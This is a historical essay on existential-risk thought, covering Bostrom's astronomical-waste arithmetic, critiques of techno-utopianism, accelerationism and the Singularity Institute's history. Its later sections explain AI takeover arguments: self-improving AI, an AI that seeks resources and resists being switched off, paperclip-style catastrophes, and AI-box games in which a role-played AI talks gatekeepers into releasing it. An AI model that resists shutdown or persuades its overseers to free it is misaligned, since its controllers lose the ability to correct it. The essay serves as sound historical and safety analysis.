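*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticises what they call the techno-utopian approach. This approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise total well-being, including by adding happy people) and a strong form of longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time). Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type. They accept that some publications that use it do not support every part of it, but they think the most widely read ones adopt much of it.

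Cremer and Kemp start from the premise that nobody can identify a loss of potential without deciding which futures would have been good. They think researchers have relied on the three beliefs to decide this, openly in Bostrom's papers and less openly in later ones. They see an advantage in Bostrom's openness, because readers can reject a transhumanist assumption if they can see it. When a definition includes only general terms such as "value" or "potential", researchers may interpret them according to their own preferences without noticing.

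Cremer and Kemp then argue that few people share these values. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90 per cent of them from men, with a median age in the early thirties. This evidence is thin, because the first survey gives only a rough upper limit on the share of philosophers who are utilitarians, and the second doesn't show how many people outside the association share its members' views. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. They also cite studies in which support for adding future people depended on the context. Their conclusion that the whole package is "likely a rare view" is a sensible guess.

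Cremer and Kemp argue that relying on a rare view is dangerous when the subject is everybody's survival, though they do not claim that rare views are false. Transhumanists regard slower technological progress as a risk, while many other people regard faster progress as one, and a researcher who adopts either view will recommend policies that everyone else has to live under. Their example is Bostrom's later essay on the "vulnerable world", which makes a case for extreme surveillance and policing to prevent catastrophe. An authoritarian government could use such a system for its own ends. Cremer and Kemp add that researchers in the field already advise politicians, so these proposals are more than idle speculation.

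The last premise is that extinction is different. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people probably want to avoid it, and a scientist can study whether a pathogen could kill everyone without deciding what humanity is for. They therefore propose splitting the field into four subjects. Philosophers would study the ethics of extinction and, separately, the merits of different kinds of society, including what would count as humanity's potential. Scientists would study the causes of global catastrophes and, separately, the causes of extinction. A wider public would decide which risks to run for which futures, through surveys and organised deliberation. Cremer and Kemp admit that no risk analysis is entirely value-free and that the four subjects will sometimes overlap.

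They also object that it is unclear how much potential humanity must lose, and how likely the loss must be to last, before a risk counts as existential. This objection does not depend on anyone's values. Without clear thresholds, two analysts can study the same danger and classify it differently. Greaves accepts some vagueness in her threshold because she considers the concept itself vague. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but it does not help someone who has to produce a repeatable risk assessment.

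### Replies to Cremer and Kemp

Defenders of the field can point out that extinction is very bad on most moral views. Carl Sagan had argued this without mentioning posthumans. One can oppose extinction because of the suffering and trauma it could bring, because we have obligations to other generations, or because humanity has value as an end in itself. Cremer and Kemp agree, and cite philosophers who hold such views, but they deny that these reasons support the claim that the deep future matters more than the present. The defenders' argument is a good defence of research on extinction, which Cremer and Kemp also want to continue, but it does little to justify the part of the definition that deals with lost potential.

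Agreement on extinction is also less complete than both sides suggest. Greaves lists several views on which early extinction might not be enormously bad, or bad at all. Some philosophers think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. Others think preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, or that the harm humans do to animals outweighs the good in human lives. Many of these people would still consider a permanent worldwide tyranny a catastrophe. Studying only extinction therefore also involves a choice about values, though probably a much less controversial one than Bostrom's in 2002.

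A narrower field would also leave out some of the worst possibilities. Greaves describes a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level for the rest of history, an unbreakable dictatorship, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Humanity doesn't die out early in any of these cases. Most of the harm comes from the damage being permanent, so a count of the initial deaths would miss it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already recommended saying "extinction risk" wherever that is enough, but they kept the broader term for cases like these.

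Cremer and Kemp partly accept this. They grant that almost nobody would want to live in some futures, and they suggest in a footnote that it may be easier to list dystopias that most moral theories reject than to agree on humanity's potential. This is a large concession, because a definition of existential risk based on such a list would cover more than extinction without depending on transhumanism. The peaceful plateau would not be on the list. Greaves suggests a compatible approach, in which researchers would use a moral discussion to choose which scenarios deserve attention and then study each one in ordinary descriptive terms, asking for instance how a government could make itself impossible to remove.

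Ord instead leaves the question of humanity's potential to later generations. He wants humanity first to reduce existential risk to a very low level and then to hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Until then, people need only avoid destroying the options. Cremer and Kemp consider this circular, because we cannot know that we are safe from existential risks until we know what counts as one, and that depends on the discussion we have put off.

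The circularity is less strict than Cremer and Kemp suggest. People can recognise a threat to good futures without knowing which futures are best. An asteroid strike, as Cremer and Kemp concede, would rule out good futures on almost any view of what makes them good. They argue more convincingly that the route to safety involves choices between values. If constant surveillance were the only protection against some weapon, the present generation would have to choose between safety and privacy, and its choice might bind later generations.

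Ord's answer also changes the verdict on the five million peaceful years. If later generations are to decide what humanity's potential is, people who have so far chosen not to become posthuman, but still could, have lost none of it. The danger would be an irreversible decision, such as a permanent worldwide ban on enhancement or a transition that left no unmodified humans, since each would close off a different set of futures.

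## The argument that safety matters more than speed

Most transhumanists wanted new technology soon, and those who hoped that medicine would cure ageing within their lifetime had a personal reason to hurry. Bostrom's Maxipok rule put avoiding existential disaster first, but in 2002 he had not worked out how much delay that could justify. Bostrom (2003) did so in *Astronomical Waste* for readers who held a particular ethical view, and concluded that a small gain in safety would justify a very long delay.

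He started from the claim that space has room for a vast number of good lives, and he assumed that what counts is total well-being, no matter when people live. A delay in developing the technology to settle space would prevent a tiny fraction of those lives, while extinction before then would prevent nearly all of them.

The ethics in Bostrom's paper came from academic philosophy. He published it in *Utilitas*, a philosophy journal, and thanked the moral philosophers John Broome and Roger Crisp, as well as Robin Hanson. His technical assumptions came largely from writers transhumanists read, including Drexler, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

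### The loss per second

Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. In his cautious estimate, each star could support 10¹⁰ people with ordinary bodies, slightly more than are alive on Earth today, for a total of 10²³ people at any one time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10²³ fewer lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 30 trillion lives per second.

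His larger estimate counts simulated minds instead of people with bodies. He assumed that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain needs at most 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. Dividing by the seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹. He also mentioned a speculative figure of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, based on the rate at which the universe's usable energy runs down, but didn't rely on it because no known technology could come close to using all that energy.

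So far the argument favours speed. Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add trillions of lives, a benefit that Bostrom said few other philanthropic causes could hope to match.

### What one percentage point of risk is worth

The argument changes direction when Bostrom adds the chance that humanity never settles space at all. A simple version of the calculation is

V = p × (T − D)

Here V is the expected value of the future, counted in years of a settled supercluster, and p is the probability of avoiding existential disaster. T is the number of years the stars remain usable, and D is the delay. If T is a billion years, a ten-year delay loses one part in a hundred million of the future. One percentage point of existential risk loses one part in a hundred, as much as a delay of ten million years.

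This calculation gives a break-even delay of at least 10 million years. That minimum applies if the extra percentage point raises humanity's chance of survival from 99 per cent to certainty. If it raises the chance from 50 to 51 per cent, the break-even delay is nearly 20 million years, because a delay makes no difference in the futures where humanity has died out anyway. Bostrom wrote that galaxies last for billions of years, so he put the figure at "over 10 million years".

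The figure measures how much delay a gain in safety would justify, and he was not proposing that anyone wait that long. Humanity would face other dangers in the meantime, and he thought we could realistically change the date by only years or decades. By that measure, almost any real gain in safety is worth any delay we could cause. He concluded that for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

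Bostrom says in the abstract that safety matters more than speed, but the paper's subtitle, *The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development*, encourages people to read it as a plea for haste. Later writers usually use "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost if humanity never spreads into space, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost while it waits. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry for effective altruists, points out this difference and suggests "astronomical stakes" for the newer meaning.

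### Testing the premises

Bostrom tried to show that the argument does not require total utilitarianism, the premise that most readers will question. It could also hold for a person who values friendship, noble character or beauty, as long as more of these goods is better and it does not matter when they occur. It could hold even if some of what matters, such as diversity, grows slowly as the population rises.

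Bostrom's comparison between safety and speed depends on how long the future lasts, not on how many people live in it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years whether the supercluster held ten billion people or 10³⁸. Even in Carl Sagan's much shorter future of ten million years, the same reduction would be worth a delay of 100,000 years. The number of lives matters when Bostrom compares existential risk with other causes, such as relieving poverty. A reader can reject that comparison and still accept that safety matters more than speed.

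However, the argument assumes that the loss of future generations would be bad, and Greaves noted that some moral views deny this. It also assumes that future lives would be good on balance. Bostrom considered this a modest assumption, because people generally think present lives are worth living and a civilisation able to settle space could surely provide better ones. Someone who expects great suffering to spread with humanity will disagree.

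Discounting can weaken Bostrom's argument more than he suggests. He says that a certain amount of it would leave his conclusion intact. But if each year counts for 1 per cent less than the year before, all future years together are worth only about a hundred years at today's value. Reducing the risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of between one and two years at ordinary levels of risk, and the choice between safety and speed becomes close. Most utilitarians reject this kind of discounting, since it makes people's happiness less important merely because they live later. Bostrom concedes in a note that they may have to compromise if our actions could affect infinitely many people, a possibility he sets aside.

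Simulated minds raise the total by a factor of 10¹⁵, but only if they have experiences, as Bostrom assumes they would. If they do not, the cautious estimate and the exchange rate still hold. More seriously, a civilisation might replace its people with software that feels nothing and think it had succeeded. Bostrom had warned in an appendix to his 2002 paper that the activities that win out in a posthuman economy might involve no consciousness. Anyone who wants to fill space with minds therefore has a strong reason to find out first whether simulated minds would be conscious.

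Multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes leads to stranger results. On the cautious estimate, a billion years of settlement would contain 10³⁰ lives. An action with a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving that future would be worth ten billion lives on average, more than the present world population. A strict utilitarian would have to choose it over saving a billion people for certain. Many philosophers take results like this as a reason to doubt the rule of maximising expected value. A practical objection is that nobody can tell whether such a remote effect would be good or bad, and an equally tiny chance of doing harm would cancel the expected benefit.

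Bostrom had put the total risk at 25 per cent or more, so he did not need tiny probabilities to show that the problem was serious. He relied on them when he claimed that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of success outweighs any effect on timing. Cremer and Kemp object to the same kind of reasoning when they describe a belief in an overwhelming obligation to avoid existential catastrophe, through "exceptional actions" if necessary. If any reduction in risk outweighs everything else, people can justify almost anything by claiming that it reduces risk.

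### If only existing people count

Bostrom then considered utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view, meaning that they see no loss when possible people are never born. If nobody alive in 2003 could live to see space settled, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the world's six billion people. He judged this loss to be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not outrank everything else.

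The transhumanist hope of defeating ageing changes this result. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of sufficiently rapid progress below about 1 per cent. If it happened, some people now alive might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. They would lose that chance if humanity died out or if they died of old age before the technology arrived. Bostrom therefore wrote that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to balance speed against safety. His argument for putting safety first was weaker for people who mainly wanted to survive themselves than for people who cared about future generations.

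More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026) returned to that case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since 170,000 people die every day without it.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence either kills everyone at once or keeps death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If the technology adds only 20 years to the original 40, the limit drops to 33 per cent.

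Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. The best delay in years, t*, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk at the start and r is the rate at which research lowers it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If the bracket comes to 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. In the first year it falls by five points, while about 2.5 per cent of people die, so waiting is worthwhile. The best delay is 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 per cent and another year of safety work would no longer offset the deaths. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is eight months.

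The best delay depends heavily on the choice of ethics. In the same example, with a starting risk of 50 per cent, applying the 2003 paper's billion-year future raises the best delay from nine years to about 170, assuming nothing else goes wrong while humanity waits. If other dangers carried a 0.1 per cent chance of existential disaster each year, and superintelligence would end them, the best delay would be about 38 years.

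Bostrom also adjusted the model for caution. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so he tried giving later years less weight than earlier ones. In one comparison, this lengthened the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4. A cure for ageing found without superintelligence could lengthen it much more, since people would be less likely to die while waiting. In many of his models, the best plan is what he called "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, because researchers could learn most from studying the actual system.

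The 97 per cent figure shows a weakness in the model. Bostrom notes that x can also mean the expected share of people killed. The model would therefore accept killing 97 per cent of humanity if the remaining 3 per cent then lived for 1,400 years, since average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would agree to this. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström takes Bostrom to mostly favour rushing, and calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances.

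Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* describes *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a "striking evolution in his thinking". Bostrom's emphasis has changed. He had already said in an interview, discussed in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, that he regretted having focused only on the risks and that never building superintelligence would be tragic. But the central argument was already in the 2003 paper, in the section on existing people, and he has not withdrawn his conclusion for those who count future generations. At the head of the online version of *Optimal Timing*, he wrote that he had planned to analyse their case too, but had left it for later work that "might never get done". In the discussion of *Optimal Timing*, a reply apparently by Bostrom says that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct.

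### Choosing the order of technologies

Technology can still advance when safety comes first. In 2002 Bostrom had proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He thought, as the Foresight guidelines argued, that some people would evade a ban on self-replicating machines, although an imperfect ban might be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments and funders could still influence which technology came first.

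Bostrom recommended faster work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and slower development of biological weapons. He also wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons in place before many states could build them. A transhumanist could therefore support nearly every technology the movement hoped for, while accepting that some should come later.

Bostrom did not always use the argument to favour delay. He wanted superintelligence early, because it could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous period before defences against nanotechnology were ready. His main exception was for people who thought it important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, since nanotechnology would make uploading easier. If each technology carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, but superintelligence would reduce the risk from nanotechnology to 2 per cent, the combined risk is about 12 per cent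 with superintelligence first and 19 per cent with nanotechnology first. But if putting nanotechnology first allowed enough time to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 1 per cent, the total for that order would fall to about 11 per cent. The right order therefore depends on estimates that nobody could make with confidence in 2002.

It is also hard to sort technologies into dangerous and protective ones. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it would help enforce regulations, but it is as open to abuse as his later "vulnerable world" proposals. People can learn how to make a disease worse from well-meant research, as they did from the mousepox experiment.

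### Max More's proactionary principle

Other transhumanists shared these hopes but reached a less cautious conclusion. In 2004 the Extropy Institute held an online meeting, the Vital Progress Summit, to discuss the precautionary principle. Stronger forms of this principle require anyone promoting a new activity to show that it is safe, even if scientists have not established that it causes harm. In *The Proactionary Principle*, Max More reversed the burden of proof, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to justify the restriction and count the benefits that people would lose.

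More argued from history that strict precaution would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. He also argued that people learn by acting, and that the common law already makes them pay for harm they could have foreseen. In *The Proactionary Principle*, the life-extension blog Fight Aging! welcomed the draft and wrote that giving up technologies "leads to millions of avoidable deaths from disease and aging".

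These arguments work well for dangers that society can survive but badly for existential risks, because nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone or sue the person responsible. A revised text of *The Proactionary Principle* that More (2005) sent to the Extropians' list gave priority to immediate threats over distant ones and to proven threats over hypothetical ones. Nearly every danger on Bostrom's list was distant or hypothetical in 2005, so this ranking also put existential risks at a disadvantage.

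The two men agreed in part. More also gave priority to irreversible harm over temporary harm, allowed restrictions when a danger was both severe and reasonably likely, and told decision-makers to prefer measures with the highest expected value. A reader who put most weight on those clauses could reach something close to Bostrom's position. People in the same small circle could study catastrophe and still resist rules meant to prevent it. Robert Freitas had commented on Bostrom's paper on existential risk and was later a keynote participant at the summit that led to More's principle.

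### Accelerationists

More has applied his principle to AI. In *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) criticises More's essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity" for implying that humanity must either stop advanced AI out of fear or hurry to get its benefits. Wood, a futurist who takes More seriously, thinks there are other choices, and differential development is one of them.

A newer movement argues more bluntly for speed. In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Tech Strikes Back*. He turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic. Its supporters want AI and other technologies to advance as fast as possible. According to a critical account, Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, one advocate argued that people who want guardrails are no better than murderers, because they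 delay AI that might save lives. Bostrom had also said that present deaths should count in favour of speed, but he weighed them against the people a disaster would kill, whom this argument leaves out.

The encyclopaedia article *Effective accelerationism* traces e/acc to the older Silicon Valley subcultures of transhumanism and extropianism, and also to the philosopher Nick Land. It describes a belief that life should spread through the universe and use ever more energy. The transhumanist newsletter Turing Church endorsed the movement in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023). A critic in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* thinks accelerationists and effective altruists imagine nearly identical futures.

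Bostrom's arithmetic implies that someone who wants a vast future in space, values it as he does and still favours maximum speed must believe either that speed adds almost nothing to existential risk or that going slowly is more dangerous. A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* who supports the proactionary principle gives the first reason, citing "alignment by default", the idea that advanced AI will turn out to share human goals without special effort. The commenter also rejects utilitarianism, so would not have to accept Bostrom's calculation anyway.

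The old members of the Extropians' list still disagree about whether safety matters more than speed. In January 2026 More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a reporter who openly sides with the supporters of AI, reports that More stressed the danger of not using advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of aging and AI might save them. Yudkowsky maintained that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill them all first.

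## The Singularity Institute and the danger of superintelligent AI

Yudkowsky was relying on an argument older than the transhumanist movement when he told the other old Extropians that superintelligence would kill everyone. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last thing people ever needed to invent, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins its account of the danger with Good.

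Good's reasoning shows that each improvement could lead to another, but not how far the process would go. Suppose a machine starts with 100 points of ability and its first redesign adds 10. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 120. If each adds one and a half times as much, the machine gains about 66,000 points in twenty rounds. Much of the later disagreement was about which case is more realistic.

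In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium, Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He asked whether anyone could prevent this, or at least guide events so that humanity would survive.

### Yudkowsky's plan to hurry

Yudkowsky discovered the idea as a teenager. In a 1998 post to the Extropians list, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library, reading a sentence about the point where "extrapolation breaks down", and thinking he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. On 18 November 1996, aged 17, he told the list about his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in a post headed *Sites*, which summed up his interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"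 (Yudkowsky, 1996).

Yudkowsky was not afraid of a superintelligence, because he expected it to be good. When someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he took this for denial. He had used his own intelligence to work out his ethics, and he was sure that a much greater intelligence would have much better ethics. He later admitted in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* that he had taken "a mysterious view of morality".

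In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky also argued for hurrying on grounds of safety. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and concluded that people had to build a superhuman AI before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. He set a target of 2010 and would have preferred 2005. Programmers would start with a "seed AI", less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. Volunteers would write the core as open-source software, companies would build an industry on it, and a non-profit "Singularity Institute" would fund the final stage. He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money. He also wanted supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and to evade any rules that passed, and he thought some laws might force the project to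 move to Australia or China.

Yudkowsky was already thinking about human extinction in 2000, but he saw it as a reason to build AI quickly because he thought the AI itself posed little danger.

### How he changed his mind

*The Singularitarian Principles* shows Yudkowsky partway through the change. It dates from January 2000, but he revised it in April 2001, and the passage quoted here probably belongs to the revision, because it mentions friendly AI. He recalled having been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether such ethics would include anything we would recognise as kindness. Superintelligences might break people up "into spare atoms", and he suggested that if they did, they might be right.

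Two months later he finished *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which described how to design a benevolent AI and how an AI's psychology would differ from a human's. He later said he had still seen this work as a precaution and had meant to start programming as soon as he had the money.

Yudkowsky dated the real break with his earlier views to late 2002 in the essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*. While working on a science-fiction story, he had imagined a physical device that forces a chosen outcome to happen without any thought. He saw that the device, human intelligence and natural selection all push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. An AI could do this with a model that predicts the results of its actions and a rule that scores those results. If a programmer replaced the scoring rule, the AI would pursue the new goal just as skilfully. Greater intelligence would improve its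 predictions without giving it any reason to adopt human morality. He concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky described how this felt. For years he had accepted that nanotechnology might kill everyone, but believed that the Singularity itself could not go wrong. He now understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", and that he should stop, because he did not know how to build a safe AI.

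Yudkowsky published both essays in 2008 and admitted he was unsure of the order of events and even the years. A commenter who remembered the period placed most of the change about a year earlier. On 9 December 2002 he was still writing that "Moore's Law goes on ticking", meaning that ever cheaper computing left little time. He added that he would like to see work on enhancing human intelligence, but nobody was willing to fund it. Records from the following year fit his account better. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute cancelled its programming-language project in 2003. That April he told his mailing list that he hoped to write a book on rationality to attract "extremely bright programmers". The dated texts therefore support a gradual change between 2000 and 2003 rather than the sudden one he remembered.

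### The institute and its donors

By then Yudkowsky was working for an organisation he had founded to build the kind of machine he now feared. Sources disagree about when it began. Beard and Torres give 2005, and Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* gives 2001. The institute's own documents point to 2000. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) opens with "Since 2000", and a note that Yudkowsky added to his plan no later than April 2001 dates the institute to July 2000. Timelines gives the date as 27 July and lists the founders as Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. The later dates may mark later events in the institute's history. It began accepting donations in April 2001, after it received tax-exempt status. The encyclopaedia article *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says it has focused on the risks of AI since 2005, the year it moved from the Atlanta area to the San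 Francisco Bay Area.

Timelines quotes the purpose the institute gave in its tax filings for 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". American charities file these forms after the year ends, so the institute may have adopted the word "Friendly" slightly after its founding. In 2010 it added a broader aim, to improve humanity's chance of surviving future technological advances. By 2013 it listed building a superhuman AI last, to be done "as necessary".

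Yudkowsky had started a mailing list called SL4 in February 2000, a few months before the institute opened. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how much strange technology a person can contemplate calmly. Members discussed superintelligence and existential risk, and some took part in his test of the common suggestion that people could keep a dangerous AI locked inside a computer. Yudkowsky played the AI over text chat, and another person played a gatekeeper who meant to keep it in. The chronology lists three games, two in 2002 and one in 2005, and the gatekeeper released the AI each time. Yudkowsky has said that he lost two other games. He kept the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether his methods would work on someone better prepared.

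The Atkinses paid for the early work. The archived encyclopaedia article *Singularity Institute* (2011) says the institute also received money from transhumanists and futurists. In 2004 and 2005 it sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's annual conference. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match up to $100,000 in donations between December 2005 and February 2006. He joined the board of advisers during the appeal, and he or his foundation remained an important donor until 2015. Jaan Tallinn, later a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, helped fund a similar appeal for $125,000 in 2010.

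The institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006 and continued the conference every year until 2012. By 2011 about 1,000 people were attending. The summits attracted scientists, investors and journalists, though many of them came to hear about new technology in general. In 2008 the institute gave a grant to OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build general AI led by Ben Goertzel, the institute's director of research. It made the grant while warning that careless work on general AI could kill everyone. The institute later lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

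### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

In November 2006 Robin Hanson started *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about errors in human reasoning. According to the encyclopaedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sponsored it. Yudkowsky became one of the blog's main writers. His essays there, later known as the Sequences, largely became the book on rationality he had hoped to write in 2003. In February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, a community site where readers could publish their own posts.

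People with no interest in cryonics or uploading could now come to the argument about AI through essays on probability and self-deception. The institute described LessWrong as a key place for recruitment, and many of its visiting fellows had first heard of it there. Some of its larger donors discovered it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky published online in instalments from 2010.

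Yudkowsky's ideas also reached Oxford by more conventional routes. He wrote two chapters for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and later a paper with Bostrom. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) treats that collaboration as the moment when Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas entered academia.

### Why carelessly chosen goals are dangerous

Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for the institute, reduced its argument to two claims. The first, Good's intelligence explosion, is that a self-improving AI could become so powerful that people could not stop it. The second, which depends on further claims about goals, is that the result could be disastrous if the AI's goals differed from ours.

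One step of the argument is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a highly capable AI could have almost any goal. Yudkowsky had already reached this conclusion about scoring rules, and Bostrom later named it the orthogonality thesis. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps he rejected, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of this step too full of jargon to judge.

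The next claim is that AIs with very different goals would have the same reasons to gain power. An AI trying to prove a theorem and one trying to cure a disease would both benefit from more computers. Neither could finish its task if someone switched it off, so both would have a reason to prevent that. Either could harm people without hating them, because people are in the way and are made of atoms that the AI could use for something else.

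Bostrom had given a short example in his 2002 paper on existential risks, in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Its makers wanted the answer as a means to something else, but they had made finding it the machine's only goal. Bostrom may not have invented the example, because *Creating Friendly AI* had already included a section called "The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", after a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He later described an AI that increases a paperclip factory's output by converting first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

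Yudkowsky and his colleagues concluded that advanced AI is dangerous by default, because the many things humans care about are a tiny part of everything a machine could pursue. If the programmers leave one of these things out of the AI's goals, the AI has no reason to protect it and may sacrifice it entirely for a slight gain on a goal they did include.

### Objections from readers and rivals

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought a machine could learn the right goals, and had proposed that it learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill space with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than we do and would not be fooled. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would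 know that a microscopic smile is not a happy person, but its training might have given it a goal that both satisfy. Better recognition therefore solves Hibbard's problem only if designers can also tie the machine's goals to what it recognises.

Others doubted that an advanced AI would have a single goal. Commenting on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko wrote that many minds do not maximise anything, and that he had seen no evidence that they start to do so when they modify themselves. His example was a program that endlessly alternates between two outputs, A and B. Another reader replied that the program maximises a score that rewards alternation. Roko answered that any behaviour can be called maximising in this way, which makes the description trivial. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximise a single score, but kept his conclusion. The objection matters because the argument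 about resources depends on an AI that keeps working toward an outcome, and describing a program as having a goal, which is possible for any program, does not show that it will keep working toward one.

Hanson had questioned Vinge's timing in 1998, and in late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated how fast the change would happen on *Overcoming Bias*, an exchange they later published as a book. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that spread between organisations, so that no single project would pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that could improve its own intelligence would also get better at making further improvements, unlike any earlier inventor. He also pointed out that fairly small changes to our ancestors' brains had given humans enormous power over other animals. Neither persuaded the other. If Hanson is right, people would probably see less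 powerful AIs go wrong first and could learn from them, and the goals of the first superintelligence would matter less.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, accepted that AI could be deadly but worried that caution would make the institute irrelevant. Commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that a small group trying to solve a harder version of the problem, with fewer methods, was unlikely to finish first. He wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, even if it would still "only probably kill us". Yudkowsky replied that if the cautious were bound to lose, "then we're all doomed". He also argued that a team could not build a powerful AI and add safety later, because goals shape the whole design. Legg's advice makes sense only if a hurried project would still be somewhat safer than its rivals.

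The most detailed criticism came from Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute (Karnofsky, 2012). He wrote that even if the institute produced a formal proof that an AI was friendly, and 100 leading experts checked it, switching the AI on would still end in disaster more than 90 per cent of the time. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers often find mistakes in their security proofs or their definitions of security. A theory of friendliness would get no such practice before its first real test.

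Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. A very intelligent program could work the same way, calculating which action would best achieve some aim and showing a person its reasoning instead of acting. He thought that nearly all existing software worked like this, and that the institute had assumed advanced AI would act for itself.

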